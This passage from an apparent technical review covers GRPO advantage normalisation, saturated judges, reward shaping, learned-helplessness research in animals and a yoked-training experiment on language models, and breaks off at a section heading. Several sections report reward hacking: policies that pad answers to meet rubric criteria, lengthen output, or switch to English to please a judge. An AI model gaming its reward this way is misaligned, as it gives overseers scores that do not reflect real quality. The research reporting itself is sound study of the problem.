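Dividing by the group's standard deviation restores the size of the update, but it can also turn a tiny difference in score into a large difference in advantage. Suppose seven answers in a group of eight score 1 and the last scores 0.99. The mean is 0.99875 and the standard deviation is 0.0033, so the seven get advantages of +0.38 and the last gets −2.65. The advantages would be the same if the last answer had scored 0, and they would all be zero if it had scored 1.

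Whenever one answer in a group of $G$ differs from the rest, its advantage is $\pm\sqrt{G-1}$, whatever the gap. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, contains a version of this result. It also points out that when the gaps are no larger than the noise in the scores, chance decides which answers get the positive advantages. (The small constant in the denominator prevents this only when the spread is about as small as the constant.)

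With right-or-wrong rewards, dividing by the standard deviation at most triples an advantage in a group of eight, because the smallest non-zero standard deviation is 0.33. But in the example with 0.99, the division multiplies every difference by about 300. *What Broke & Why* warns that dividing by the spread amplifies nearly unanimous groups. With right-or-wrong rewards, this is true only compared with not dividing, because an evenly split group still has the larger multiplier on its update.

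*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a lower bound on the noise in these updates that is inversely proportional to the variance of the reward. Other things being equal, a tenfold smaller standard deviation raises the bound a hundredfold.

*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) explains that the division evens out the influence of different prompts, which makes training steadier. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each score as true quality plus noise. Normalising helps when the quality differences are large compared with the noise, and hurts when the scores are noisy and close together. In the paper's experiments, leaving out the division improved results with dense, noisy rewards and made little difference with sparse, noise-free ones. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes the same problem in image generation, calls it "illusory advantage", and attributes reward hacking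 to it.

### Predictions that collapsed to 50 percent

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, ran into trouble with the division in practice. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to predict how people choose between two gambles, using a dataset called choices13k. The model wrote out its reasoning and then predicted the percentage of people who would pick each option. Its main reward was

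$$r = 1 - |\text{predicted share} - \text{actual share}|$$

with 0 for an invalid prediction and a small bonus for correct formatting. If 71 percent of people chose an option, predictions of 48, 50 and 52 percent earn 0.77, 0.79 and 0.81.

With standard GRPO, the model ended up repeating one line of reasoning for every problem. It computed the expected values of both gambles and then predicted 50 percent for each. Zhu, Xie and colleagues tried squared error, cross-entropy and bonuses for diverse predictions, but none of them prevented the collapse. Removing the division by the standard deviation prevented it, and the mean squared error on new problems fell from 0.069 before training to 0.015.

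They attribute the collapse to the division, which gives extra weight to problems whose rewards have a small spread. The data may have determined where the predictions ended up, because 50 percent was also the most common human result. If 50 percent is correct and eleven answers in a group of twelve predict it while one predicts 52, the division gives the exception an advantage of −3.32, the same as an invalid answer would get in its place. If 71 percent is correct, the prediction of 52 gets +3.32 instead, so magnifying small differences doesn't by itself favour 50 percent. It would do so only if problems where 50 percent is correct had more influence overall, which they didn't test.

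The same team also trained a model on random numbers in place of the human choices. This model also collapsed to predicting 50 percent, even though training no longer included the division. Predicting 50 percent was the best answer because it minimises the expected error when every percentage is equally likely. The model's reasoning often turned into gibberish in several languages, presumably because no reasoning could improve the prediction. A model can therefore collapse to one output either because training magnifies small differences between nearly equal rewards or because the reward favours that output.

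### Judges that give too many top marks

Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *GRRM*, measured saturation in judges of machine translation. They compared pointwise scoring, in which the judge sees one translation at a time, with joint scoring, in which it sees the whole group. Across seven test sets, Gemini-2.5-Pro gave the top mark to 28–64 percent of translations when scoring pointwise and 22–40 percent when scoring jointly. DeepSeek-R1 gave it to 19–47 percent when scoring pointwise and 3–13 percent when scoring jointly.

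They then trained one small judge of each kind on Chinese–English translations and used each one as the reward for a 7-billion-parameter translation model. The pointwise judge's rewards rose quickly and levelled off near the maximum early in training. The jointly scored rewards rose more slowly and kept fluctuating. The table shows translation quality after training, scored out of 100 by a separate model.

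| Training | Chinese to English | English to Chinese | English to seven other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 85.5 | 76.8 | 65.7 |
| GRPO, pointwise judge | 89.0 | 45.5 | 8.2 |
| GRPO, joint judge | 89.9 | 87.9 | 83.9 |

The model trained with the pointwise judge tended to answer in English when the prompt asked for another language. The model's translations into English improved, so the judge did reward a real improvement, but it failed to penalise answers in the wrong language.

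Saturation is only part of the explanation. The pointwise judge also ranked translations less accurately than the joint judge, getting 49 percent of pairs right on average compared with 64 percent. Random guessing would get 40 percent. A conventional reward model with continuous scores also led to English answers, though the damage was much smaller. The training settings largely followed a recipe that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so magnified differences between nearly tied scores probably weren't the cause.

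Comparing outputs can also produce misleading or saturated scores. A judge that scores several translations together can give a high score to the best of a bad set. *QUEST* (2026) trained agents to write research reports, and their pointwise scores were close to 1 in about half of cases. It then switched to comparing each report with one from a stronger teacher model, but the agents lost almost every comparison, so the scores collapsed to 0.

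Whether saturation gets worse during training depends on the measure. Chen, Jiang and colleagues recorded 32,653 groups of answers from their rubric-based training. In about a quarter of the groups, every answer had exactly the same score, and in 95.5 percent of these ties the shared score was at least 0.8. The share of exact ties didn't rise during training, but the average standard deviation of scores within groups fell from 0.073 to 0.064. In *ConRub-Med* (2026), which trained a model to answer medical questions, exact ties rose from 2.8 percent of groups in the first epoch to 7.7 percent in the third, and the share of those ties at the maximum score rose from 65 to 85 percent.

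Answers can tie at the top score even when the judge has made no mistake. *ConRub-Med* had a second judge compare pairs of answers from 847 tied groups, and that judge found a usable preference in only 90 of them. In the rest, the answers may have been equally good, or their differences may have been too subtle for the second judge too. To tell whether the rubric had failed or the policy was repeating itself, Chen, Jiang and colleagues also measured how similar the answers in each group were.

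### Flattening the reward on purpose

A ceiling can also protect the policy. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, replaced the reward model's score $r$ with

$$r_{\text{RL}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r - r_{\text{ref}})}}$$

where $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the score of a reference answer to the same prompt. They call the method Preference as Reward, or PAR, because under the usual model of human preferences this is the probability that a person would prefer the new answer to the reference. An answer that matches the reference gets 0.5. Raising the score by one point from there adds 0.23 to the reward. Raising it from four points above the reference to five adds only 0.011.

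Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B with PPO for one epoch and had DeepSeek-V3 compare each trained model's answers with those of the model before reinforcement learning. The win rates in the table are corrected for length, since judges tend to prefer longer answers.

| Reward used in training | Win rate (percent) | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 50.0 | 899 |
| Raw score | 0.1 | 2,008 |
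| Clipped around a running average | 0.0 | 3,096 |
| Rescaled between running minimum and maximum | 67.0 | 1,159 |
| PAR | 70.8 | 1,207 |

The raw reward-model score kept rising while the answers got worse. A simple cap on the reward and a stronger KL penalty each lowered the reward-model score and raised the win rate. Clipping scores around a running average failed completely, perhaps because the ceiling could rise along with the scores.

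The benefit was smaller under GRPO. Fu and colleagues take this as a sign that PAR works mainly by keeping PPO's value model stable, since GRPO has no value model. GRPO's division by the standard deviation could also explain the smaller benefit, because it undoes most of the flattening. A trainer who wants a reward ceiling to weaken the updates therefore has to leave out the division. For example, if three answers score 4, 5 and 6 points above the reference, PAR squeezes their rewards to 0.982, 0.993 and 0.998, but the normalised advantages are −1.36, +0.36 and +1.00, not far from the −1.22, 0 and +1.22 that the raw scores would give.

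A bounded reward also makes the average reward level off while the raw score is still rising. If a policy's typical answer goes from 4 to 6 points above the reference, the PAR reward rises by less than 0.02. Fu and colleagues suggest stopping training at this plateau, because the win rate was still high when the plateau began.

The ceiling removes both the incentive to exploit the reward model and the incentive to improve. This is worthwhile if the reward model's highest scores are mostly errors. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that they often were when training models of about 25 and 150 billion parameters at ByteDance. Adding five million new prompts to the training set brought no improvement. On about 90 percent of the new prompts, the reward model rated the policy's answer above a reference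 that was supposed to be excellent. When the researchers read the answers, many were worse than the reference, and higher scores went with more frequent and more severe reward hacking. They chose instead to train on the tenth of new prompts with the lowest scores.

A ceiling on reward scores is a worse trade when a better judge is available. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that the result of training depends mainly on how accurately the reward scores the best answers, and a ceiling discards information about how those answers differ. Joint scoring in the translation study recovered some of that information and led to better translations, so the quality differences near the top were real and the policy could learn from them.

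### What the policy learns near the ceiling

When a judge gives every answer in a group the same score, that score cancels out of the advantages, and only the other parts of the reward affect the update. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves this for a reward that combines a judge's score for the reasoning with a test of whether the reasoning leads to a working result.

In that case, the part of the reward that still differed between answers was something the trainers wanted, but it could as easily be a side feature. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recent training recipe, lowers the reward of over-long answers whose raw score is positive. If all the answers in a group tied for the top score, even a small length penalty on one of them would make length alone determine the update.

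*MO-GRPO* (2025) shows one part of a reward taking over in this way. It trained a model to translate into Japanese with rewards for accuracy and readability. GRPO under-optimised accuracy, the reward with the lower variance. The policy first avoided difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese characters. Normalising each reward separately before adding them fixed the problem. But if a reward has a small variance because its judge has saturated, separate normalisation would also magnify that judge's noise.

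Length is the best-documented side feature. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the bias toward length to the training data, in which people and judges systematically prefer longer answers, so the reward model learns to treat length as a rough sign of quality. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, the average answer more than doubled in length during training on the raw score. Shen and colleagues instead describe syntactic patterns that raised scores without improving the answers.

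Rubrics have a similar weakness, because an answer can meet many criteria just by including certain content. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that training raised scores on such criteria while answers became longer and contained more incorrect claims. The paper acknowledges that this is a correlation. In *ConRub-Med*, scoring each criterion as met or unmet produced higher training rewards than a three-level scale (about 0.79 vs. 0.75) but worse medical answers (49.3 vs. 51.5). Longer answers can earn more credit under the two-level scale, but the experiment didn't establish that this caused the drop in quality.

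*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) has stronger evidence of a cause. When a reward adds up weighted criteria, a policy can make up for missing a critical one by meeting several easy ones. The trained model covered more criteria, but its answers were less appropriate by physicians' standards than the untrained model's. The researchers then kept the wording of the criteria fixed and required related criteria to be met together. This improved appropriateness without reducing coverage, so adding up the scores was at least partly responsible for the decline. However, easy criteria add as much to the score in the middle of the scale as near the top, so a policy can start padding its answers long before the scores saturate.

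## Learned helplessness in animals

In the 1960s, psychologists gave dogs a series of electric shocks that nothing the dogs did could stop. A day later, many of the dogs failed to escape shocks that they could have stopped by jumping over a barrier. The psychologists called this learned helplessness. A language model trained on rewards that don't depend on its answers seems to be in a similar position. How far the comparison holds depends on the reward regime and on why the dogs gave up, which researchers still dispute.

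### The 1967 experiment

Overmier and Seligman had shown that inescapable shocks in one apparatus made dogs fail to escape shocks in another. The cause could have been the shocks themselves or the lack of control over them. To separate the two, *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock* (Seligman and Maier, 1967) compared three groups of eight dogs.

Dogs with control hung in a harness and received 64 shocks, about 90 seconds apart. They could end each shock by pressing a panel beside their heads; otherwise it lasted 30 seconds. Yoked dogs received the same number of shocks in the same harness, but their panels did nothing. The remaining eight dogs received no shocks before the test.

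The test took place in a shuttle box, which has two compartments separated by a shoulder-high barrier. Ten seconds after the lights dimmed, a shock came through the floor, and the dog could end it by jumping the barrier. If the dog didn't jump, the trial stopped after a minute. The dogs that had been shocked in the harness took this test 24 hours later.

| Group | Average time to jump (seconds) | Average failures in 10 trials | Dogs that failed at least 9 trials |
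|---|---|---|---|
| With control | 27.0 | 2.6 | 0 of 8 |
| Yoked | 48.2 | 7.3 | 6 of 8 |
| Unshocked | 25.9 | 2.3 | 1 of 8 |

A week later, five of the six helpless dogs again failed on every trial.

The groups were small, and the researchers had excluded six other dogs, two of them because they never learned to press the panel. Excluding slow learners could have made the group with control look better than it was, although one of the two later escaped normally in the shuttle box and the other was too ill to test. The evidence soon included many more than eight dogs. Maier and Seligman (1976), in *Learned Helplessness*, count about 150 dogs that received inescapable shocks between 1965 and 1969. Two-thirds of them failed to learn to escape, compared with about 5 percent of several hundred dogs that had not received such shocks. The other third escaped normally, with no cases in between.

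A second experiment in the 1967 paper tested whether earlier experience of control protects a dog. Nine dogs first learned to escape in the shuttle box, then received 64 inescapable shocks in the harness, and still escaped normally afterwards. Nine dogs that went straight to the harness showed the usual failure to escape. Another nine had their first session in the shuttle box with shocks they couldn't end, and they did no better than the dogs that went straight to the harness. The protection therefore came from having had control, not from familiarity with the box. The protected dogs also pressed the useless panels in the harness more often than dogs with no earlier shocks.

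### Church's objection

A yoked design is meant to hold everything constant except control, but the psychologist Russell Church had argued a few years earlier that it doesn't. According to *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026), his objection was that each shock ends when the animal with control acts, so the shocks fit that animal's behaviour better than its partner's. Testing more pairs doesn't remove this bias.

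Suppose half of all dogs are sensitive to shock and half are tough. Sensitive dogs with control press the panel quickly and get short shocks, while tough dogs with control press slowly and get long ones. Suppose also that long shocks do lasting harm, but only to sensitive dogs. Then no dog with control is harmed, but a quarter of the yoked dogs are, because they are sensitive and have a tough partner. The yoked group does worse on average, even though no dog has learned anything about control.

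Seligman and Maier gave every yoked dog the same series of shocks, totaling 226 seconds, although later descriptions often say that they paired individual dogs. Each shock lasted as long as the average for that trial in the group that could control the shocks. Using averages doesn't remove the bias, because a sensitive yoked dog still gets longer shocks than it would have if it could stop them.

Maier and Seligman reply in a footnote that Church was criticising the use of yoked animals as a control group, whereas in their experiments the yoked animals are the experimental group. This changes the label but leaves the comparison and the mismatch between dog and shock as they were. Later experiments on rats provide a better answer.

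### The original account

Seligman and Maier explained the yoked dogs' failure in four steps:

1. At first, shock makes every dog struggle, with or without control.
2. A yoked dog learns that the shock is as likely to end when it makes a given response as when it doesn't.
3. A dog's incentive to act during a shock is the expectation that acting makes the shock more likely to end. Without that expectation, it acts less.
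4. Shock in the new apparatus brings back what the dog learned in the old one, so it doesn't try there either.

The second step was the radical one in 1967. Most learning theorists thought that animals learn from what follows a response. To learn that a response makes no difference, an animal must also keep track of what happens when it doesn't respond. Maier and Seligman later made this their definition of an uncontrollable outcome $O$, which requires that, for every response $R$,

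$$P(O \mid R) = P(O \mid \text{not } R)$$

A response that brings relief half the time gives an animal control if relief comes 20 percent of the time without it, but not if relief comes half the time anyway.

Their 1976 paper adds that expecting to have no control makes a dog slow to notice that a response has worked. An untreated dog that jumped the barrier once usually kept doing so. About a third of the dogs that had earlier received inescapable shocks also jumped successfully after a few trials, but then went back to enduring the shock.

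The dogs' behavior counted against two simpler explanations. A stronger shock didn't make them move, though it should have if they had merely got used to shock. Some jumped the barrier between trials, so they hadn't lost the physical ability to jump. The theory also suggested a treatment. Experimenters dragged three helpless dogs back and forth across the box so that crossing ended the shock, and the dogs began to escape on their own after 20, 35 and 50 crossings.

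The theory says that events affect behaviour through beliefs about control, so a false belief in control should also help. Maier and Seligman cite experiments by Glass and Singer in which students heard loud noise. Some believed they could stop it by pressing a button, but the experimenters had asked them not to press it, and none did. These students did as well on later tasks as students who actually controlled the noise.

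### The 2016 revision

In *Learned Helplessness at Fifty* (2016), Maier and Seligman reversed the central claim. They argued that passivity is the default, unlearned response to prolonged shock, and that animals can learn that they have control.

*From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) reviews the evidence, mostly from male rats that could end shocks to the tail by turning a wheel. Shocks excite the dorsal raphe nucleus, a cluster of cells in the brainstem that releases serotonin into other regions, where it suppresses escape and heightens fear. If turning the wheel ends the shock, a circuit linking the prefrontal cortex, striatum and thalamus detects this, and the prefrontal cortex then inhibits the dorsal raphe nucleus. This inhibition does not start in yoked rats, which receive the same shocks but cannot end them.

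Two experiments manipulated this circuit independently of whether rats could control the shocks. In one, researchers silenced the prefrontal cortex while rats received escapable shocks. The rats turned the wheel as efficiently as usual, but later failed to escape in a shuttle box, as yoked rats do. In the other, researchers activated the prefrontal cortex during inescapable shocks, and the rats later escaped well even though they had had no control over those shocks.

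The silencing experiment is also the better answer to Church's objection. Those rats ended their own shocks, so the shocks matched their behaviour as closely as in any group with control, yet the rats still became helpless.

Female rats learn to turn the wheel as well as males do, but having control doesn't protect them. During the task they rely on a habit circuit, which links a situation to a response without registering whether the response causes the relief. When researchers blocked a dopamine receptor in the females' prefrontal cortex, activity shifted to the other circuit, and control then protected them. Two animals can therefore make the same response equally well, with the same results, and still cope differently with the next task.

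The revision also offers an explanation for why helplessness usually fades within two or three days. Inescapable shock desensitises receptors that normally restrain the serotonin cells, and they take a few days to recover. The dogs that still failed after a week had received more shocks during the first test, which may have prolonged the effect. But one older result doesn't fit this explanation, because Maier and Seligman reported in 1976 that rats still failed a week after a single session.

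The behaviour of the three groups in 1967 doesn't distinguish between the accounts. The yoked dogs should do worse than the other two groups if they learned that they had no control, but also if shock causes passivity and control cancels it. The case for the revision therefore rests on the brain experiments, and *Is Learned Helplessness Learned*, a 2021 commentary, argues that this evidence isn't yet sufficient. That seems right about the yoked animals. The experiments show that the prefrontal cortex can prevent passivity, but not that yoked animals learn nothing. Silencing the prefrontal cortex in yoked rats made no difference, so their passivity probably doesn't depend on that region, but they could have learned something that is stored elsewhere.

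### How often trying pays

Taking away an animal's control usually also reduces how often its efforts are rewarded. Teodorescu and Erev (2014), in *Learned Helplessness and Learned Prevalence*, suggested that helplessness might result from the lower frequency of reward rather than the loss of control.

In one experiment, 120 students chose keys from a grid for 100 turns. Trying a new key took away 1 point and gave 11 points with a fixed probability. Choosing a key they had already tried had no effect on their points. For the first 50 turns, half of the students were yoked, meaning that they got the rewards another student had earned, whatever they chose, but still lost a point for each new key they tried. They regained control of their rewards for the last 50 turns.

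When new keys earned a reward 10 percent of the time, students in both groups cut their exploration from about 70 percent of turns to about 40 percent. This was a mistake for students with control, because a new key still gained them 0.1 points on average. When new keys earned a reward 20 percent of the time, students with control kept exploring on about 70 percent of turns. Yoked students dropped to about 40 percent and explored less even after regaining control, although the gap was no longer statistically clear in the last 25 turns. When new keys were always rewarded, yoked students resumed exploring as soon as they regained control. The classic pattern of helplessness appeared only at the 20 percent setting.

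Teodorescu and Erev explain this by assuming that people decide from a few remembered attempts. With a 10 percent chance of reward, three attempts contain no reward 73 percent of the time, so trying looks worse than it is.

The experimenters also measured perceived control by asking people to predict the rewards for various choices. Perceived control didn't differ between the two groups at the middle setting, where helplessness appeared, which counts against an explanation based on beliefs about control. But the groups at that setting differed only in whether they had been given control, so control must have mattered somehow, whether or not people were aware of it.

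Hew and Bramley, in *Causal inference and learned helplessness*, found the opposite pattern. Their 93 participants moved sliders to keep a third slider inside a target zone. Some trained on a system that responded weakly and erratically, then everyone took a test on systems that responded reliably. People who had trained with little control intervened less in the test. The size of the target zone affected how often people earned points but made no detectable difference to how often they intervened.

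This doesn't refute Teodorescu and Erev. Hew and Bramley acknowledge that changing the size of the zone is an imprecise way to vary reward, and that their low-control condition combined weak effects with extra noise. Together, the two experiments suggest that control and reward frequency can each matter, depending on the task.

### Helplessness as an inference

Computational models make the original account more precise by treating helplessness as a reasonable conclusion from misleading experience. *A Bayesian Formulation of Behavioral Control* (Huys and Dayan, 2009) describes control as a property of an agent's prior, which is its beliefs about a new environment before it acts. An agent that has experienced uncontrollable events expects less control in the next environment.

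A toy example shows why a single success may not be enough to keep a dog trying. Suppose a dog can respond in ten ways. In a controllable box, exactly one response ends the shock, and it always works. In an uncontrollable box, the shock has a 10 percent chance of ending after any response. If the dog jumps and the shock ends, its belief about which box it is in shouldn't change, because this was equally likely in both. A dog that was 90 percent sure of having control should now expect the next jump to work with 91 percent probability. If past experience had lowered its belief in control to 5 percent, it should expect only 14.5 percent. A dog with the lower expectation has little reason to jump again, much like the dogs that escaped once and then stopped.

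Lieder, Goodman and Huys (2013), in *Learned Helplessness and Generalization*, asked whether this kind of learning could explain why helplessness transfers from one task to another. Their model learns at several levels, from what a particular action does in one situation to how controllable situations tend to be. After inescapable shock, the model fails to escape and learns about rewards more slowly, as animals do. This shows that such inference would be enough to produce both effects, but not that animals make it.

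### Skinner's pigeons

Rewards can also arrive regardless of behaviour, as when Skinner (1948), in *"Superstition" in the Pigeon*, gave hungry pigeons food at regular intervals. Six of the eight birds developed a clear ritual. One turned counterclockwise between feedings, another repeatedly thrust its head into a corner of the cage, and two swung their heads and bodies like a pendulum.

Skinner attributed the behaviour to accidental reinforcement. If a bird happened to be turning when the food came, it turned more often, so it was more likely to be turning when food next came. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) repeated the experiment with closer observation and found that most birds ended up pecking shortly before the food arrived. Accidental reinforcement should have produced a different habit in each bird, so at least some of the behaviour probably came from the way pigeons naturally anticipate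 food.

Seligman and Maier point to evidence against the same mechanism in the helpless dogs, where a yoked dog might have learned to lie still because a shock happened to end while it was lying still. Inescapable shock had the same effect on dogs that were paralysed with curare during the shocks and so could not have practised any movement or posture.

Free food can also slow later learning. Maier and Seligman describe an experiment by Welker in which some pigeons pecked a key for food, some received food without having to do anything, and some had almost no training. When all the pigeons later had to press a treadle for food, those that had received free food learned most slowly. A habit of waiting beside the food hopper could have caused this as easily as a belief that effort is pointless.

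### Matching the animals to reward regimes

Maier and Seligman's definition of control also appears in the mathematics of policy gradients. If each answer has its own logit, the average update to the logit of answer $k$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta z_k] = \alpha\,\pi(k)\,\big(1-\pi(k)\big)\,\Big(\mathbb{E}[r \mid k] - \mathbb{E}[r \mid \text{not } k]\Big)$$

The last bracket is the average reward when the policy gives answer $k$ minus the average reward when it gives any other answer. For a reward of 1 or 0, this is the difference between the two probabilities in their definition. In the three-answer example where only C is correct, C has probability 0.1 and the bracket is 1, which gives the +0.09 calculated earlier.

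An outcome the animal can't control therefore corresponds to an uninformative reward, for which the average policy-gradient update is zero. The table matches each animal to the closest training regime.

| Animal | What it receives | Closest regime | Effect of the reward on the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog with control | Shorter shocks if it presses | Informative reward | Makes pressing more likely |
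| Yoked dog | Shocks of varying length, whatever it does | Random reward | Random drift, plus any bias from clipping |
| Dog in the second experiment | Five-second shocks, whatever it does | Uniform penalty | Drift without a baseline, nothing with the group mean |
| Skinner's pigeon | Food, whatever it does | Uniform praise without a baseline | Strengthens whatever the policy happens to do |
| Unshocked dog | Nothing | Tied group in GRPO | Nothing |

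The closest counterpart to a yoked dog is a model rewarded by coin flips, because in both cases outcomes vary regardless of what the learner does. A model whose answers all get the same score is more like a dog that was never put in the harness, because when every group of answers ties, the reward has no effect on the model.

Unavoidable punishment matches a uniform penalty only if the trainer doesn't subtract a baseline that cancels it. In the 1967 paper, the yoked dogs in the main experiment received uncontrollable shocks of varying length, while every inescapable shock in the second experiment lasted exactly five seconds. If each shock counts as the reward for one answer, GRPO would make ordinary updates on the varying shocks and none on the constant ones. Dogs became helpless in both experiments, so a comparison of each outcome with the group average did not cause their helplessness.

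Skinner's explanation of the rituals resembles the committal updates that Chung and colleagues studied, in which rewarding a learner for whatever it has just done makes it do the same again. A baseline equal to the usual amount of food would stop this process. Skinner's pigeons may have performed the rituals for other reasons than the one he gave, though. A policy narrowed by praise could also be slow to learn a new task, simply because it would rarely try the new correct answer.

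Teodorescu and Erev's experiment has a partial counterpart in GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Suppose a group of eight answers corresponds to eight students with control, six of whom try a new key while two repeat an old one. If each explorer has a 10 percent chance of reward, there is a 53 percent chance that all six fail. In that case the explorers score −1 and the other two score 0, which gives each explorer an advantage of −0.58. When exactly one explorer succeeds, that explorer gets an advantage of +2.63 and the other five get −0.46 each, so the six advantages add up to only +0.35.

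Averaged over all possible outcomes, the six explorers' advantages add up to −1.6, so training would discourage exploration even though exploring yields a net gain on average. Without the division, the total is +0.15 and training would encourage exploration. The division gives a common small loss more influence than a rare large gain, much as relying on a few memories does. The resemblance is loose, because GRPO would still discourage exploration at the 20 percent setting, where students with control kept exploring. It also depends on the cost of trying new keys. If they were free, all rewards in a group without a success would be equal, and the group would not change the policy.

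### What a policy-gradient update lacks

In the original account, an animal learns how much its actions matter and carries that knowledge into a new situation. In plain policy-gradient training, the difference in reward between answers affects the size and direction of the update, but the algorithm doesn't keep an estimate of that difference afterwards. PPO's value model learns to predict how much reward will come, but not whether the reward depends on the answer.

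The helpless dogs seemed to learn too little from a successful jump, whereas storing a low prediction would strengthen learning from a success. If the value model has learned to predict −1 and an answer earns 0, the advantage is +1, so the update reinforces that answer. In GRPO, the only correct answer in a group gets the same large advantage whether ten or ten thousand failed groups came before it.

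The update also involves no inference from "nothing has worked" to "nothing will work". Training on one task can affect another because both use the same parameters, but the update rule contains no variable for how controllable tasks are in general. A large network might learn to represent something like this, but researchers would have to test for it. They couldn't infer it from the reward being uninformative.

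On the revised account, helplessness requires a stress response but no inference. Prolonged shock changes the state of the brain directly, whether or not the animal learns anything. A policy-gradient algorithm has no equivalent response, since a penalty is only a number in its formula. Only the benefit of learning under control could carry over to a language model, and Schulz's experiment was able to test it.

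## The yoked experiment on language models

Schulz trained pairs of identical language models on the same rewards, which depended on the answers of only one model in each pair. Schulz then trained both models on a new task to measure their plasticity, the speed at which a model learns from further training. Tests of a model's current answers don't measure plasticity, because two models with equal scores can respond very differently to the next round of training.

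Using copies also deals with Church's objection to yoked animals. Unlike two dogs, which differ before the first shock, two copies of a model start with the same weights. After that, only the reward rule and random draws can make them differ, and the random draws don't systematically favour either copy.

### The button game

The main experiments trained 37.7 million parameters of Qwen3-0.6B, all in the last four of its 28 layers. The model played a text game in which it chose A or B twice and received a reward only after the second choice. Schulz had first taught it to answer BA in this game and AB in a second game, using 128 updates of supervised training.

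Each pair of copies then made 64 updates, with eight plays of the game per update. The copy with control had a 90 percent chance of a reward of 1 if it answered BA and a 10 percent chance if it answered anything else. Its yoked twin received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. For all copies, every update also included the same supervised step toward AB in the second game.

Answering B first reduced either copy's reward by 0.2. This penalty represented the effort of pressing the panel in the dog experiments. Without it, a yoked copy's answers wouldn't have affected its reward, so the copy couldn't have shown anything like the dogs' reduced pressing. But the penalty also meant the yoked copy's net reward wasn't strictly uninformative, because answering A first earned 0.2 more on average.

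Across the first eight pairs, the copies with control answered BA in 4,039 of 4,096 plays, while the yoked copies did so in 634. The yoked copies mostly switched to AA, which avoids the penalty.

### What the rewards did to each copy

Schulz used REINFORCE with the average reward of the other seven plays as the baseline, so the eight advantages in an update always add up to zero. If all eight answers are BA, their gradient terms cancel, even when the rewards differ. The copies with control gave another answer only 57 times in 512 updates, so the rewards contributed nothing in at least 455 updates, or 89 percent. Control in this experiment mostly meant an occasional correction that kept a known rule in place.

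The yoked copies received a reward of 1 in almost nine plays out of ten because their twins did so well, which is closer to unearned success than to inescapable shock. In about 40 percent of updates, all eight rewards were 1, so only the cost distinguished between the answers. In the rest, the random rewards pushed harder than the cost but in no consistent direction, while the cost always favoured A.

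### Measuring later learning

Each copy carried only its weights into the new task. Schulz cleared the prompt, so no copy could read its own history, and reset the optimizer. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023) show in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks* why leftover optimizer averages can matter. When a task changes suddenly and the gradients grow, Adam's average gradient adjusts sooner than its average squared gradient, so the steps become far too large, which can ruin the network. Schulz also rescaled the weights without changing any answer, because the scale of the weights can affect how fast a network trains.

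The new task was another two-turn game, with X and Y in place of A and B. Each copy learned each of the four possible sequences in separate runs of 32 updates, with the same reward probabilities and cost as before. The updates used the exact expected reward, which a game with only four sequences makes easy to compute, so luck in sampling played no part. If $P_k$ is the expected reward minus the expected cost after $k$ updates, a copy's gain is

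$$\frac{P_1 + P_2 + P_4 + P_8 + P_{16} + P_{32}}{6} - P_0$$

Schulz reports differences in gain in points, each worth 0.01 of reward.

### Faster learning after control

The copies with control gained an average of 4.02 points more than the yoked copies, and they did better in all eight pairs. The advantage was largest, at 5.39 points, on the sequence that matched BA, where earlier practice could explain it.

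The results for the sequences that matched AA and BB are more persuasive. The copies with control started with a lower probability of giving these answers than their twins, by 2.4 and 0.9 percentage points, but after four updates their probability was higher by 9.7 and 12.2 points. This lead is stronger evidence than the gain alone. Both kinds of copy came close to the maximum within 16 updates, so a copy that started lower would gain more just by catching up, but that wouldn't put it ahead.

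All eight pairs came from one starting model, so Schulz repeated the experiment with new ones, each trained separately on the two games.

| Starting models | Advantage (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One Qwen3-0.6B, eight pairs | 4.02 | 2.76 to 5.16 |
| Eight new Qwen3-0.6B, three pairs each | 3.02 | 2.47 to 3.57 |
| Four Qwen3-1.7B | 3.90 | 2.29 to 5.51 |

The advantage was positive for every starting model, but its size varied by sequence. In the first eight pairs, it was at least 3.27 points on all four sequences. With the eight new starting models, it was only 0.61 points (interval −0.52 to 1.82) on the sequence that matched AB. This sequence reverses the one that earned rewards, so it should have been the best test for ruling out an effect of practice. Schulz notes that all copies had kept practising AB in the second game and already gave that answer often in the new task.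 The evidence for faster learning in general therefore comes mainly from the other two unrewarded sequences.

### A benefit, not a harm

A gap between twins could mean that control helped one copy or that the lack of control harmed the other. To distinguish these possibilities, Schulz trained reference copies that received only supervised updates on the second game and learned nothing from rewards. The table compares the three kinds of copy, using the eight new starting models.

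| Comparison | Difference in gain (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| With control minus yoked | 3.24 | 2.38 to 4.09 |
| With control minus reference | 3.81 | 3.29 to 4.34 |
| Yoked minus reference | 0.56 | −0.22 to 1.50 |

The yoked copies learned, if anything, slightly faster than the reference copies, and the interval excludes a deficit of more than 0.22 points. The lack of control therefore did little or no harm, and nearly all of the gap between the twins comes from faster learning in the copies with control.

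The dogs showed the opposite pattern, in that only the yoked group differed from the unshocked one. The copies fit the 2016 revision in just one respect, which is that control produces the difference. They have no stress response for control to suppress.

Two features of the comparison make the zero point less clear than it looks. The yoked copies learned to avoid the cost, and a benefit from that could have hidden some harm from the random rewards. The reference copies made 64 updates toward AB in the second game, with nothing to maintain BA in the first. Because the two games share parameters, the occasional corrections in the copies with control may have helped by preventing interference between the games. Testing the starting model on the new task would show whether control improved performance or only prevented a decline.

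### Practice without rewards

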